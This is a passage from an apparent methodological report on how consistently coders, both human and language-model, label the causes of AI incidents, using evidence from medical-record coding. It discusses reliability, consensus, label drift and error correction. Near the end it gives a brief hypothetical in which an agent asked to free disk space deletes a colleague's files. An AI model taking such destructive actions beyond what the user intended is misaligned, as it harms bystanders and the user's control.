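Another option is to add a category for cases that fall between two others. The DSM-5 trials tested a new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, and its kappa was about 0 for adults and 0.05 for children. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, concluded that the new diagnoses for this mixture had not improved the poor reliability of depression. The MIT label "other", in its March 2026 wording, is a similar category for causes that are partly human and partly AI. Coders no longer have to choose between human and AI for these causes,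 but they now have two boundaries to disagree about, one between human and "other" and one between "other" and AI.

Better rules also don't help if coders ignore them. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases from a list of 30 disorders, a task much like coding an AI incident from articles. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases. Alpha was 0.48, and two doctors given the same case agreed about 55% of the time. In one case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% of the doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. The international criteria give schizophrenia precedence in such a case, but Boberg and colleagues found that doctors did not apply this rule consistently. The researchers had not told them to work through the criteria, so a stricter procedure might have helped. Experience made no significant difference.

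Standards for judging the results have changed too. In the 1970s, leading researchers considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, but in the DSM-5 trials anything from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good". The result for schizophrenia, 0.46, was therefore "good" although it was lower than the 0.57 that prompted the reforms.

Atherton and McGregor (2026) sharpen one of the AI Incident Database's rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. They tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is more precise than CSET's "may not have occurred" because it sets a threshold of probability and specifies the comparison. But editors use the test to decide whether an event belongs in the database. Under the guide, the system need not be the sole or dominant cause, so the test cannot settle whether to classify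 the cause as "AI" or "human".

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks anyone proposing a new taxonomy for definitions clear enough to settle disputes. It does not ask for a test in which independent coders apply the definitions, which would be the most direct way to find out whether they are clear enough.

### Discussion and consensus

Discussion can correct simple mistakes, such as a date one coder overlooked, and it reliably makes two coders agree. To find out whether it does more than that, researchers need to compare the pair's classifications with those of a second pair who discussed the same cases separately.

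In one such test, thirteen physicians reviewed 95 hospital records of patients with severe laboratory abnormalities, such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. They rated how much medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been, then discussed each case in pairs and rated it again. The figures below are reliability coefficients, where 1 means perfect reliability.

| Judgment | Same pair, before discussion | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
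|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Partners agreed much more after discussing a case, but physicians from different pairs agreed only slightly more than before. Even before discussing a case, partners agreed more than physicians from different pairs, probably because they had learned each other's habits on earlier cases. So a team whose members have worked together for months can get an inflated agreement figure even if it measures agreement before discussion.

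Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009) found an even larger gap in a Dutch national study of adverse events, *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*. Pairs of physicians reviewed 4,272 records, with each physician working independently before the two resolved their disagreements. Kappa between the independent reviews was 0.64. When a second pair reviewed 119 of the records, kappa between the pairs was only 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45). That estimate is imprecise, but even its upper end is well below 0.64. Zegers and colleagues concluded that two physicians with a consensus procedure were no more reliable than one.

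Group pressure may be one reason. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* that a dominant member can sway a group and that members may conform to one another. If the less confident coder usually defers to the more confident one, the consensus label mostly reflects one person's opinion.

Many AI incident labels depend on discussion, including CSET's peer-reviewed labels, Li and colleagues' labels for generative AI, and the MIT pilot's consensus labels. None of these teams has reported whether a second group would reach the same consensus.

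### More coders

Averaging independent judgments works better than discussing them, at least in theory. Suppose that 40% of the variation in one coder's ratings reflects real differences between incidents and 60% is random error. A single coder's reliability is then 0.40. If three coders rate every incident independently, averaging their ratings cuts the random part to a third, from 60 to 20, and leaves the real part at 40, so the average has a reliability of 40 / (40 + 20), or 0.67.

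The Spearman-Brown formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, gives the result for any number of coders:

Rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one coder and k is the number of coders.

| Coders | Reliability of their average, if r = 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 |

The first extra coder adds 0.17. The last three together add only 0.13.

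The formula also shows that the 13 physicians gained little from discussion. For whether care had caused the problem, reliability across pairs rose from 0.36 before discussion to 0.40 after, while averaging two ratings should have raised it to 0.53. For quality of care, it rose from 0.14 to 0.17, while averaging should have raised it to 0.25. Both gains were only about a quarter of what averaging should have produced.

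Harder judgments need many more reviewers to reach the same reliability. *Profiling quality of care* reports the reliability of a single review, which is the share of variation in reviewers' ratings that came from real differences between patients' care. It was 0.46 for diabetes, 0.26 for chronic lung disease and 0.16 for acute conditions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take 5, 12 and 21 reviewers respectively.

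The formula is designed for numerical ratings. Researchers cannot average labels such as "human" and "AI", but they can have coders vote and publish the split, such as two to one, which gives readers more information than a consensus label.

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had thirty physicians judge whether medical care had caused each of 319 poor outcomes after patients left hospital. The physician least inclined to blame care did so in 7% of cases, and the most inclined did so in 68%. The physicians did not unanimously blame care in any case, and the median kappa between two physicians was 0.26.

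Nobody knew the correct answers, so the study used latent class analysis to estimate reviewers' accuracy from their pattern of agreement. This method assumes that each outcome either was or was not an adverse event, and that reviewers err independently. On these assumptions, 48% of the outcomes were adverse events, and an average reviewer had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 83%. If one such reviewer blames care, the probability that care was the cause is about 77%. It rises to 93% if two reviewers both blame care, and to 98% if three all do.

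These probabilities fall quickly for rare labels. If only 5% of the outcomes had been adverse events, three equally accurate reviewers who all labelled an outcome an adverse event would be right about 74% of the time. Only about 2% of the labelled incidents in the AI Incident Database are pre-deployment, so even three matching votes for that label would be worth checking.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because some cases mislead many reviewers at once. If 14 of the 30 physicians blamed an outcome on care, Forster and colleagues' method gives a probability above 99% that it was an adverse event, even though most of the physicians disagreed. This is because 14 votes is closer to the 19 expected for a real adverse event than to the 5 expected for other outcomes. But when a case misleads many reviewers, a vote of 14 to 16 mostly means that the case is hard.

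### Recording doubt

Coders can also say how sure they are. In Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy of technical failures, coders mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain it applies and "potential" if they think it more likely than usual. They link each label to passages in the reports and can add comments explaining their choice. A second coder who disagrees can then see whether the first relied on a different passage or read the same one differently.

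A researcher who counted only the causes labeled "known" would have to discard most of the data. The first 41 incidents had about 300 labels, and 49% of them were "known". Pittaras and McGregor say a system's goal is nearly always known. If every goal label was "known", only about 39% of the labels for methods and failure causes were. The remaining incidents would probably be the ones with the most detailed press coverage.

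The markers need testing too, because two coders may disagree about what counts as "known" and what counts as "potential", as Jiao and colleagues' coders sometimes disagreed about their worst-case flag.

A single "unclear" label is simpler, but it can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders agree on 57 of 60 easy incidents and 24 of 40 hard ones, or 81% overall. If they instead mark the hard incidents "unclear" and the researcher excludes those, agreement rises to 95%, even though the coders are no better at judging causes. Researchers should report how many incidents they excluded and how well the coders agreed on which ones were unclear.

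The AI Incident Database mostly records doubt in words. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use terms such as "allegedly", to avoid routine "Unknown" tags, and to explain uncertain decisions briefly in an optional note. This works well for someone reading a single entry, but a researcher who wants to count only the well-supported labels cannot easily filter hundreds of entries by their notes.

### Better evidence

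Coders will still disagree about some incidents, whatever the rules are, because the reports lack the facts. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A coder who saw only the conversations might have chosen "AI" and attributed the behavior to training data. As Ezell and colleagues recount, xAI then disclosed that a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. That disclosure allows a coder to justify "human" and "post-deployment". It is still unclear whether whoever made the change expected Grok to raise the subject everywhere.

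Ezell and colleagues look for causes of this kind in three places: how developers built the system, the conditions it was working in, and its own errors of reasoning or action. For the three MIT labels, the most useful evidence would be:

| Label | What the report would need | What a coder could then establish |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A log of the system's actions, the instructions it received and the responses from its tools | Whether the system erred or did as a person told it |
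| Intent | The user's requests, and company records of known problems | Whether anyone expected the harm |
| Timing | Dated records of training, prompt changes and software updates | When the fault arose |

Better evidence doesn't necessarily raise agreement. In the Swedish study of health software, the manufacturers' findings changed many labels but hardly affected kappa, so a test of agreement alone would have missed any improvement.

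Editors can get some of this evidence without new reporting laws. For an entry's first source, Atherton and McGregor advise them to prefer public documents that directly establish the event, such as court filings, recall reports and official investigations. Many of these documents appear months after the news coverage, so someone would have to recode the incident when they do.

### Replacing people with language models

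A language model can label a whole database under one set of instructions without getting tired. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time on average. This consistency isn't evidence of accuracy, because a program that labeled every incident "AI" would score 100%.

Models have often agreed with people better than people agree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports this for incidents in which self-driving vehicles injured people and for chatbot incidents, and Popchanovska and colleagues found it for responses to incidents. A simpler explanation than greater accuracy is that the models' labels contain less random error. If each person's labels combine a part that people share with random error, a model whose labels matched the shared part exactly would agree with each person at roughly the square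 root of the agreement between two people.

| What coders judged | Kappa between people | Its square root | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle injuries | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot incidents | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Responses to incidents | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.84 and 0.88 |

The predictions are rough, since kappa is not exactly a correlation, but they fit surprisingly well. The models behave like consistent coders who have learned what people tend to agree on, including both correct readings of the reports and any shared mistakes. If most people choose "AI" whenever a headline blames the machine, a model that does the same will match them closely.

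The first two results also come from very few comparisons, with three to six pairs of people for each topic. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that one person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot incidents, possibly because that person had seen the model's labels. The paper does not rely on that result.

Labels from several models can be combined by vote, as human coders' labels can. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 kinds of security weakness or marked them out of scope. Voting removes random errors but not errors the models share, which are likely if they were trained on similar text.

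Shared errors also make the Spearman-Brown formula overstate how accurate averaged ratings are. Suppose 40% of the variation in each model's ratings reflects the real causes, 30% reflects mistakes that all the models make, and 30% is random. The agreement between two models is then 0.70, and the formula gives 0.93 for the average of six. Averaging shrinks the random part from 30 to 5 but leaves the shared mistakes at 30, so the real causes account for only 40 of the remaining 75, or 53%.

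People who write instructions for a model can also fit them too closely to the test cases. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their labels under the EU AI Act, especially where the labels differed from the human consensus, and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together, always on the same ten incidents. The five together helped Opus 4.6 reach the human baseline.

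Some of that improvement may be luck. If six versions of the instructions each led to the right label 60% of the time, any one version would have a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten incidents right. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of the six would do so would be about 67%. The versions overlap, which lowers that chance, but the model also wrote the clarifications to correct mistakes on these incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative did not revise the causal instructions in this way. If it later does, it will need to test them on new incidents.

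People who check a model's work can also adopt its errors. Atherton and McGregor warn editors about automation bias, the habit of trusting generated text without opening the source. A reviewer who first sees the model's label and fluent justification will probably agree with the model more often than one who reads the articles first.

### A reliability check for a causal codebook

A useful test of the MIT labels would begin with coders who had no part in writing them. Four would be enough to form two separate pairs. They should receive the published definitions and the raw reports, but not the existing labels or a model's summary. In a study that partly met these conditions, Bajaj gave the second coder only the definitions and the incident descriptions, without examples or prior discussion.

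The number of incidents two coders need to classify depends on the label. The DSM-5 researchers aimed for a standard error below 0.1, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 either side of the kappa. The table shows how many randomly chosen incidents two coders would need to meet that target if the true kappa were 0.60 and they used each label as often as the AI Incident Database does now. The figures are approximate because they come from the usual large-sample formula.

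| Label | Incidents for a standard error of 0.1 | Incidents for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 80 | 320 |
| Intent | 65 | 255 |
| Timing | 660 | 2,600 |

A random sample of 300 would therefore give reasonably precise figures for entity and intent. But it would contain only about seven pre-deployment incidents, and reaching the smaller standard error for timing would require more incidents than the database holds. The DSM-5 researchers handled rare disorders by including more patients who seemed likely to have them, then weighting the results to match the clinic's usual mix. Researchers could similarly add the incidents now labelled pre-deployment or "other", which number at most 50. They would still need the random sample to find cases that the current labels miss. At 15 minutes an incident, four coders would need a combined total of about 350 hours to classify all 350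 incidents.

Each coder should submit a full set of labels before talking to anyone, and the researchers should publish those labels. They should report the table of counts, percent agreement, alpha and how often each coder used each label, separately for entity, intent and timing. The SESAME checklist, which Griffey and colleagues designed for medical studies, would be a good model for the rest of their report. It covers whether reviewers worked independently, how they reached consensus and what standard of causation they used.

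Each pair should then discuss its own disagreements, separately from the other pair, and produce a set of consensus labels. If the two sets agree no better than individual coders did at the start, consensus has not made the labels more reliable. Researchers who want to test a language model on the same incidents should finalize its instructions beforehand and compare its labels with each coder's first labels and both sets of consensus labels.

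None of this would show whether the labels are true. To test that, the researchers could pick another 30 incidents whose cause a court or official investigation later established, and give the coders only the earlier press coverage. If the coders got 24 of the 30 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 63% to 90%. That range is wide, and incidents that reach a court are not typical, but the test would directly measure how often causal labels based on news reports are correct.

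## How labels drift over time

A reliability test measures agreement at one moment. Coders could agree almost perfectly in both 2022 and 2026 but mean different things by the label "human" each year. Drift is a change in how coders apply a label that does not come from a change in the events, and on a chart it looks just like a real trend.

Labels can drift for four main reasons: the definitions change, different coders take over, coders gain a reason to prefer one label or look harder for cases that fit it, or new kinds of cases appear that fit the old categories badly. All four have affected medical records, and there are signs of each in AI incident data.

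### Revised definitions

In 1999 the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10) for coding causes of death. To measure the effect, government statisticians took deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9 to get a comparability ratio, where 1 means no net change. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) published the first estimates in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10*.

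| Cause of death | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 |
| Suicide | 1.00 |
| Homicide | 1.00 |
| Accidents | 1.03 |
| Septicaemia | 1.19 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 |

The deaths were the same, so the differences come from the coding rules. The count of pneumonia deaths fell 30%, largely because ICD-10 more often treats pneumonia as a consequence of another illness on the certificate and counts the death under that illness. Without the ratio, a comparison of 1998 with 1999 would have shown pneumonia deaths falling by almost a third. The ratios for suicide and homicide are close to 1, so a revision does not necessarily change judgments of intent.

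Injury coding shifted when US hospitals moved to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015. In *Interrupted time series design*, Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018) followed injury hospitalisations in Kentucky across that date. The share coded as unintentional rose from 83.1% in September to 87.5% in October. After allowing for the existing trend, they estimated an immediate rise of 3.34 percentage points in unintentional injuries and a fall of 3.39 points in injuries of undetermined intent. They traced these changes to the new default rule for unknown intent. The unintentional share had been rising by about 0.04 points a month, a rate that would have taken seven years to produce the same increase.

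*Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition* (Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues, 2021) found a similar break in 274,439 hospitalisations of young adults in 12 states. Recorded assaults fell there too.

A sudden jump in the month of a revision is good evidence that the coding changed, but a gradual change is harder to interpret. In Kentucky, the rates of assault and firearm injuries did not jump when the coding switched in October 2015, but their trends changed afterwards, which could reflect real changes in violence. Slavova and colleagues therefore tested whether a break at some other date fitted the data better, since the switch could not have caused a change that began before it.

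Revisions can also leave out needed codes. The first version of ICD-10-CM that hospitals used had no code for overexertion, and one was added only a year later. During that year, the overexertion category in the proposed reporting scheme contained only people who had slipped or tripped without falling, so strained backs seemed to become rare and then common again.

CSET's two schemes for AI incidents differ more than ICD-9 and ICD-10 do. CSET (2023, later updated) reports that its team developed the second scheme and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. Researchers can convert some fields from one scheme to the other. "High" autonomy in the first, for example, is "level 1" in the second, and both mean that no human oversees the system as it acts. They can't convert the intent fields, because one describes the system's behaviour and the other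 its purpose. Readers can also confuse the two schemes, because the AI Incident Database describes the taxonomy on its page for the first scheme as "the second edition".

The second scheme's definition of AI harm also excludes many more incidents in some sectors than in others. The AI Incident Database lists 15 incidents in education, of which 6 meet the definition, and 16 in law enforcement, of which 14 do. If a researcher adopted the definition partway through a series, the count for education would fall by more than half, while the count for law enforcement would hardly change.

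The MIT entity label has changed less visibly. On the AI Incident Database page, "other" covers causes that are ambiguous or are neither human nor AI, such as a software toolchain that either a human or an AI could exploit. In the March 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues list risks from human-AI interaction first under "other". For a coder who blames both the detector and the principal at Kenwood High School, "other" therefore fits only under the newer wording. If the tracker's next labels follow that wording, "other" could grow well beyond its present 0.8% without any change in how incidents happen. A fourth level for shared causes would have kept them separate from unclear ones.

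Adding categories of harm can create a trend in reported severity. In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced its severity scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker has since added three kinds of harm to the original ten: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Some of its charts classify each incident by its highest rating in any category. If the original ten ratings stay the same, the three new ones can raise an incident's classification but can't lower it. The new categories may well be justified, but versions of these charts from before and after they were added are not comparable.

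### New coders

Coding can change when the coding staff change, even if the codebook stays the same. In spring 2013 the Kentucky hospital with the most injury patients went from recording a cause for over 95% of them to about half. That drop alone lowered the completeness of the whole state's data by more than five percentage points for three months. Slavova and colleagues consider such lapses plausible when coding staff change, because hospitals didn't need the codes for payment and state law didn't require them. Sebastião and colleagues discarded a month of data on completeness because one large trauma centre had recorded no cause for over 98% of its hospitalisations.

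The effect of even a national rule change depends on who applies it. In the seven states where the completeness of coding fell significantly in October 2015, the drop ranged from 2.8 points in New Jersey to 22.8 in Nevada. These drops reflect missing codes, not different choices of code. But the New York physicians who reviewed hospital records differed fourfold in how readily they found that care had caused an injury, so a new team can also change a rate by judging causes differently.

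A database that relies on one language model replaces its only coder whenever it changes the model. In April 2025 Mylius described the tracker's tool as calling "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release could change the coder without anyone editing the codebook. In June 2025 the tracker relabelled every incident up to 1116 with a new version of the tool. By June 2026 the tool no longer followed the newest release, running on Sonnet 4 although Sonnet 4.6 was available. The MIT AI Risk Initiative then announced that it would reclassify the full set of reports with an updated choice of model and revised instructions.

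It is not clear whether this has happened. The home page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, which lists 1,600 incidents, mentions no reclassification and says a systematic validation study is still incomplete. The published shares offer an indirect clue. The Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an older page, put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's "high risk" class, and the MIT AI Risk Repository now puts 26% there. The older page's other figures imply a total of about 1,220 incidents, so about 425 were high risk. If the newer share refers to all 1,600 incidents, about 415 are now high risk.

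The database therefore gained almost 400 incidents with no net increase in high-risk ones. Either hardly any of the new incidents were high risk or, more plausibly, some older incidents have lost that label. The label belongs to the taxonomy whose instructions the team rewrote. The overall figures for causes have hardly changed, with about half of incidents intentional and 2% pre-deployment on both pages. But many individual labels can change while the overall figures stay stable, as happened in the Swedish study of health software.

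Relabelling the whole database means that one model codes every year, so a change of model cannot by itself create a trend between 2021 and 2025. The model may still treat the years differently, for example because its training data included details of famous older incidents that are not in the reports. But figures published at different times can no longer be compared. Someone who looked at the two versions of the AI Incident Database page, with human shares of 43% and 28%, would conclude that people were causing a rapidly falling share of incidents, whereas the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

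According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor used traditional machine learning to identify incidents until November 2024, when it switched to language models. The language models also separate incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have. The OECD is applying the new method to older incidents, but until it finishes, a jump in the data in late 2024 could come from the change in classifier.

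### Incentives and attention

Coders also drift when someone has a stake in which label they choose. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each patient according to diagnostic group. *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) examined patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections between 1989 and 1996. The share that hospitals placed in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at for-profit hospitals and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit status. Changes in patients' health are unlikely to explain why the rise was so much larger at the for-profit and converted hospitals.

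Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-studied case of this kind. Insurance claims suggested that severe sepsis was becoming much more common and less deadly. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* points to two other influences: growing awareness of sepsis among clinicians and coders, and payments that reward hospitals for coding patients as sicker. If hospitals began to use the sepsis codes for milder cases, whose patients were more likely to survive, both trends could appear in the claims without any change in the disease.

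*Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (Rhee et al., 2017) tested this by applying one fixed definition to clinical records. It counted a patient as having sepsis if the records showed both failing organs and signs of serious infection, such as blood cultures and several days of antibiotics. From 2009 to 2014, the sepsis rate rose by a statistically insignificant 0.6% a year under this definition, compared with 10.3% a year in billing codes.

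Codes can hide a rise as well as exaggerate one. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that between 2009 and 2018, sepsis increased by 2.8% a year in clinical records but fell by 4.0% a year according to codes that named it explicitly. A researcher who has only the codes therefore can't assume which way they have drifted and correct for it. In *Sepsis-coded hospitalisations and associated costs in Australia*, hospitalisations with a sepsis code rose from 18.6 to 51.3 per 10,000 people, and the vaguest code, for unspecified sepsis, accounted for 58% of the increase. That suggests looser coding, but confirming it would require clinical records.

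Sepsis codes can change this much partly because they miss so many patients. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers of patients' records found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, while explicit codes identified it in 1.0%. If most cases have no code, hospitals can double the recorded rate just by coding more carefully. The definition has also changed. Experts agreed on one in 1991 and have revisited it several times since, according to *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome*.

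Nobody is paid according to how the cause of an AI incident is labeled, so there is currently no direct financial motive to favor one label, but new reporting laws may create a similar motive. Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, normally within 15 days. This gives developers a reason to describe a doubtful case as misuse by a customer. If databases then use the developer's account, the label "human" could become more common without any change in how systems fail.

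Press attention already affects the data. The AI Incident Database (2026) reported in its spring roundup that deepfake scams remain prominent in the press and therefore in the incidents it collects, and that a Guardian article had taken up the previous roundup's analysis of deepfake fraud as a business model. A database can thus help create the coverage that supplies its next entries. Such coverage mainly changes which incidents get recorded, but it probably also affects how coders read them. A coder who has processed fifty deepfake scams will recognise the next one from fewer clues, as clinicians did with sepsis.

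### New kinds of incident

Labels begin to drift when new cases don't fit the categories and coders have to improvise. A change in the mix of cases is not drift by itself. If scams make up more of the incidents, the share labeled intentional should rise.

This happened in American hospitals in 2019, when people began arriving with severe lung injuries from vaping. By February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 2,807 patients who were hospitalised or died, but a dedicated code took effect only that April. Until then coders had to use existing codes, such as those for lung damage from chemicals. Use of those codes therefore rose for a reason unrelated to their usual causes, and the condition was missing from the coded record for most of the outbreak.

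Generated media, which is involved in around half of reported incidents, similarly makes the MIT entity label harder to apply consistently, because a coder can attribute a deepfake to either the person who requested it or the system that made it. In the older *Risk Classification Overview*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. A rule for which entity to label in deepfake cases would have affected few of CSET's first 100 incidents, but today it could shift the share of incidents attributed to humans by tens of percentage points.

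AI agents make the intent label harder to apply. Under the MIT scheme, an incident is intentional if the harm was an expected outcome of "pursuing a goal". Suppose a user tells an agent to free up disk space and it deletes a colleague's files. The agent was pursuing a goal, and deletion was the expected result of the command it ran, but the user did not expect it. In 2021, coders rarely had to decide whose goal counts, but the AI Incident Database now reports a pronounced cluster of incidents involving agents.

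Editors can add tags for new technology, but this again leaves gaps in older entries. In October 2026 Atherton and McGregor introduced or expanded standard tags for AI agent systems, coding assistants and several kinds of synthetic media. Editors apply the new rules to new entries and to older ones they are already revising, but they do not have to research the systems involved in every old incident. Agents will therefore seem to become more common partly because editors tagged fewer of the early cases. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging two names for the same company or system can change its incident count without any new incident, and they advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

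| Date | Change | What happened to older incidents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | CSET began work on its second scheme | The first scheme's labels remain on a separate page |
| June 2024 | CSET stopped coding | No newer incidents have CSET labels |
| November 2024 | The OECD's monitor adopted language models | Relabelling under way |
| June 2025 | The MIT tracker adopted a new version of its tool | All relabelled |
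| March 2026 | Revised wording for the MIT entity level "other" | No announced relabelling for this reason |
| June 2026 | The MIT tracker's team planned a new model and instructions | Full relabelling promised |
| October 2026 | The AI Incident Database adopted new editorial rules | Not redone by default |

### The case against freezing the categories

Keeping definitions fixed prevents breaks, but the categories can lose their meaning over time. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a technology-based taxonomy designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". Its counts would be consistent from year to year, but readers would learn almost nothing from them about recent incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice between stale categories and constant revision as an open problem.

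The MIT causal labels are less exposed to drift than a list of technologies, because people and AI systems will go on causing harm, intentionally or not, whatever technology the systems use. But what a label covers can change while its name stays the same, which is harder to notice. Researchers can usually tell that cases have stopped fitting the labels when the "other" category grows. The tracker's model hardly ever uses "other", so incidents that fit badly end up under "AI" or "human" and researchers don't see that growth.

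Adding a field disrupts comparisons over time less than redefining one. If coders kept the old entity label and also recorded whether people and the system had contributed jointly, the old series could continue beside the new one. Coders would have to do part of the work twice, though, and at some point the old label will no longer be worth the effort. When a definition has to change, researchers can still measure how much the change shifts the series.

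### Bridge coding

In bridge coding, coders label the same sample under both the old and the new rules, as the US statisticians did with the deaths from 1996. Suppose the MIT AI Risk Initiative wanted to adopt the March 2026 wording for the entity label and tried both versions on 200 randomly chosen incidents, with these invented results:

| | New wording: human | New wording: AI or other | Total |
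|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording: human | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Old wording: AI or other | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The comparability ratio for "human" is 48 / 60, or 0.80. Suppose the database had 150 human-caused incidents in the last year of the old wording and 130 in the first year of the new one. The raw counts fall by 13%. Multiplying the first count by 0.80 gives 120, so the adjusted counts rise by 8%.

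A sample of 200 incidents is too small to show whether 130 is a rise or a fall. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 0.67 to 0.96, so the adjusted count could be anywhere from 100 to 144. With 800 incidents and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.73 to 0.87.

The ratio also shows only the net change. Here 24 incidents changed labels, but the human total fell by only 12. The new wording may not have caused all of those changes, because a language model doesn't always give the same incident the same label. Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent in the MIT pilot, and at that rate about 12 labels in 200 would change even with the same instructions. The team should therefore also run the old wording twice, to see how much change to expect from the model alone.

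A single ratio can mislead if the mix of incidents has changed. Suppose 24 of the 60 incidents labelled human under the old wording were scams. If the new wording halves the number of scams labelled human and leaves the other 36 incidents unchanged, the overall ratio is still (12 + 36) / 60 = 0.80. But for an earlier year with 100 incidents labelled human, only 10 of them scams, the correct adjusted figure is 5 + 90 = 95, while the overall ratio gives 80. Because deepfake scams have grown so fast, researchers would need separate ratios for scams and for other incidents.

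Human coders have to work with samples, but a language model can label the entire database under both sets of rules. This removes the sampling error and makes the ratio unnecessary, provided the team keeps the old labels. AI companies retire old models, so a team that overwrites its labels may later be unable to reproduce them. Any incidents that coders labelled under both of CSET's schemes would already provide a small sample for linking the two. For the tracker, the easiest precaution is to publish each complete set of labels, with the model's name and the exact instructions, before replacing it.

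## What coding errors do to published shares and trends

Two widely used claims about what causes AI incidents come from the tracker's labels. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of all reported incidents were intentional, and both the intentional share and the share attributed to humans rose every year between 2021 and 2025. Some of the labels behind these figures are wrong. Nobody can correct the figures yet, because the tracker's team has not published error rates for each causal label, but simple algebra shows how far ordinary mistakes could move them.

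### From the true share to the published one

Suppose coders label every incident intentional or unintentional. The published intentional share then has two parts: intentional incidents that the coders recognised, and unintentional ones that they mislabelled. If p is the true share, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity:

observed share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

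p = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails when Se and Sp add up to 1. Coders are then equally likely to label an incident intentional whether or not it was, so their labels contain no information about the true share.

In the hospital records of gunshot wounds from Miller and colleagues, coding errors raised the share of accidents from a true 13.7% to a recorded 35.2%. Coders recognised 148 of 168 accidents (Se = 0.881) and correctly excluded 775 of 1,059 other injuries (Sp = 0.732). The formula gives 0.881 × 0.137 + 0.268 × 0.863 = 0.352, which matches the recorded share. About two thirds of the injuries coded as accidents were not accidents, because other injuries outnumbered accidents six to one.

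The formula was bound to fit here because the error rates came from the same patients. Error rates measured elsewhere can make a figure less accurate. In the North Carolina study, hospitals coded as accidents about 77% of the visits that had a firearm code. Correcting this figure with the error rates from Boston and Seattle raises it to 82%, but the researchers who read the ambulance records judged only about 10% of the injuries to be accidents.

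### What a reported 50% could mean

The error rates in this table are invented, and each row starts from a published intentional share of 50%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True intentional share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 31% |

If coders mislabel intentional incidents as unintentional about as often as they do the reverse, the published figure is nearly right. The third row, where the true share is 69%, would better fit a coder who chooses "unintentional" whenever the evidence is thin, and the last row would better fit one who readily assumes intent.

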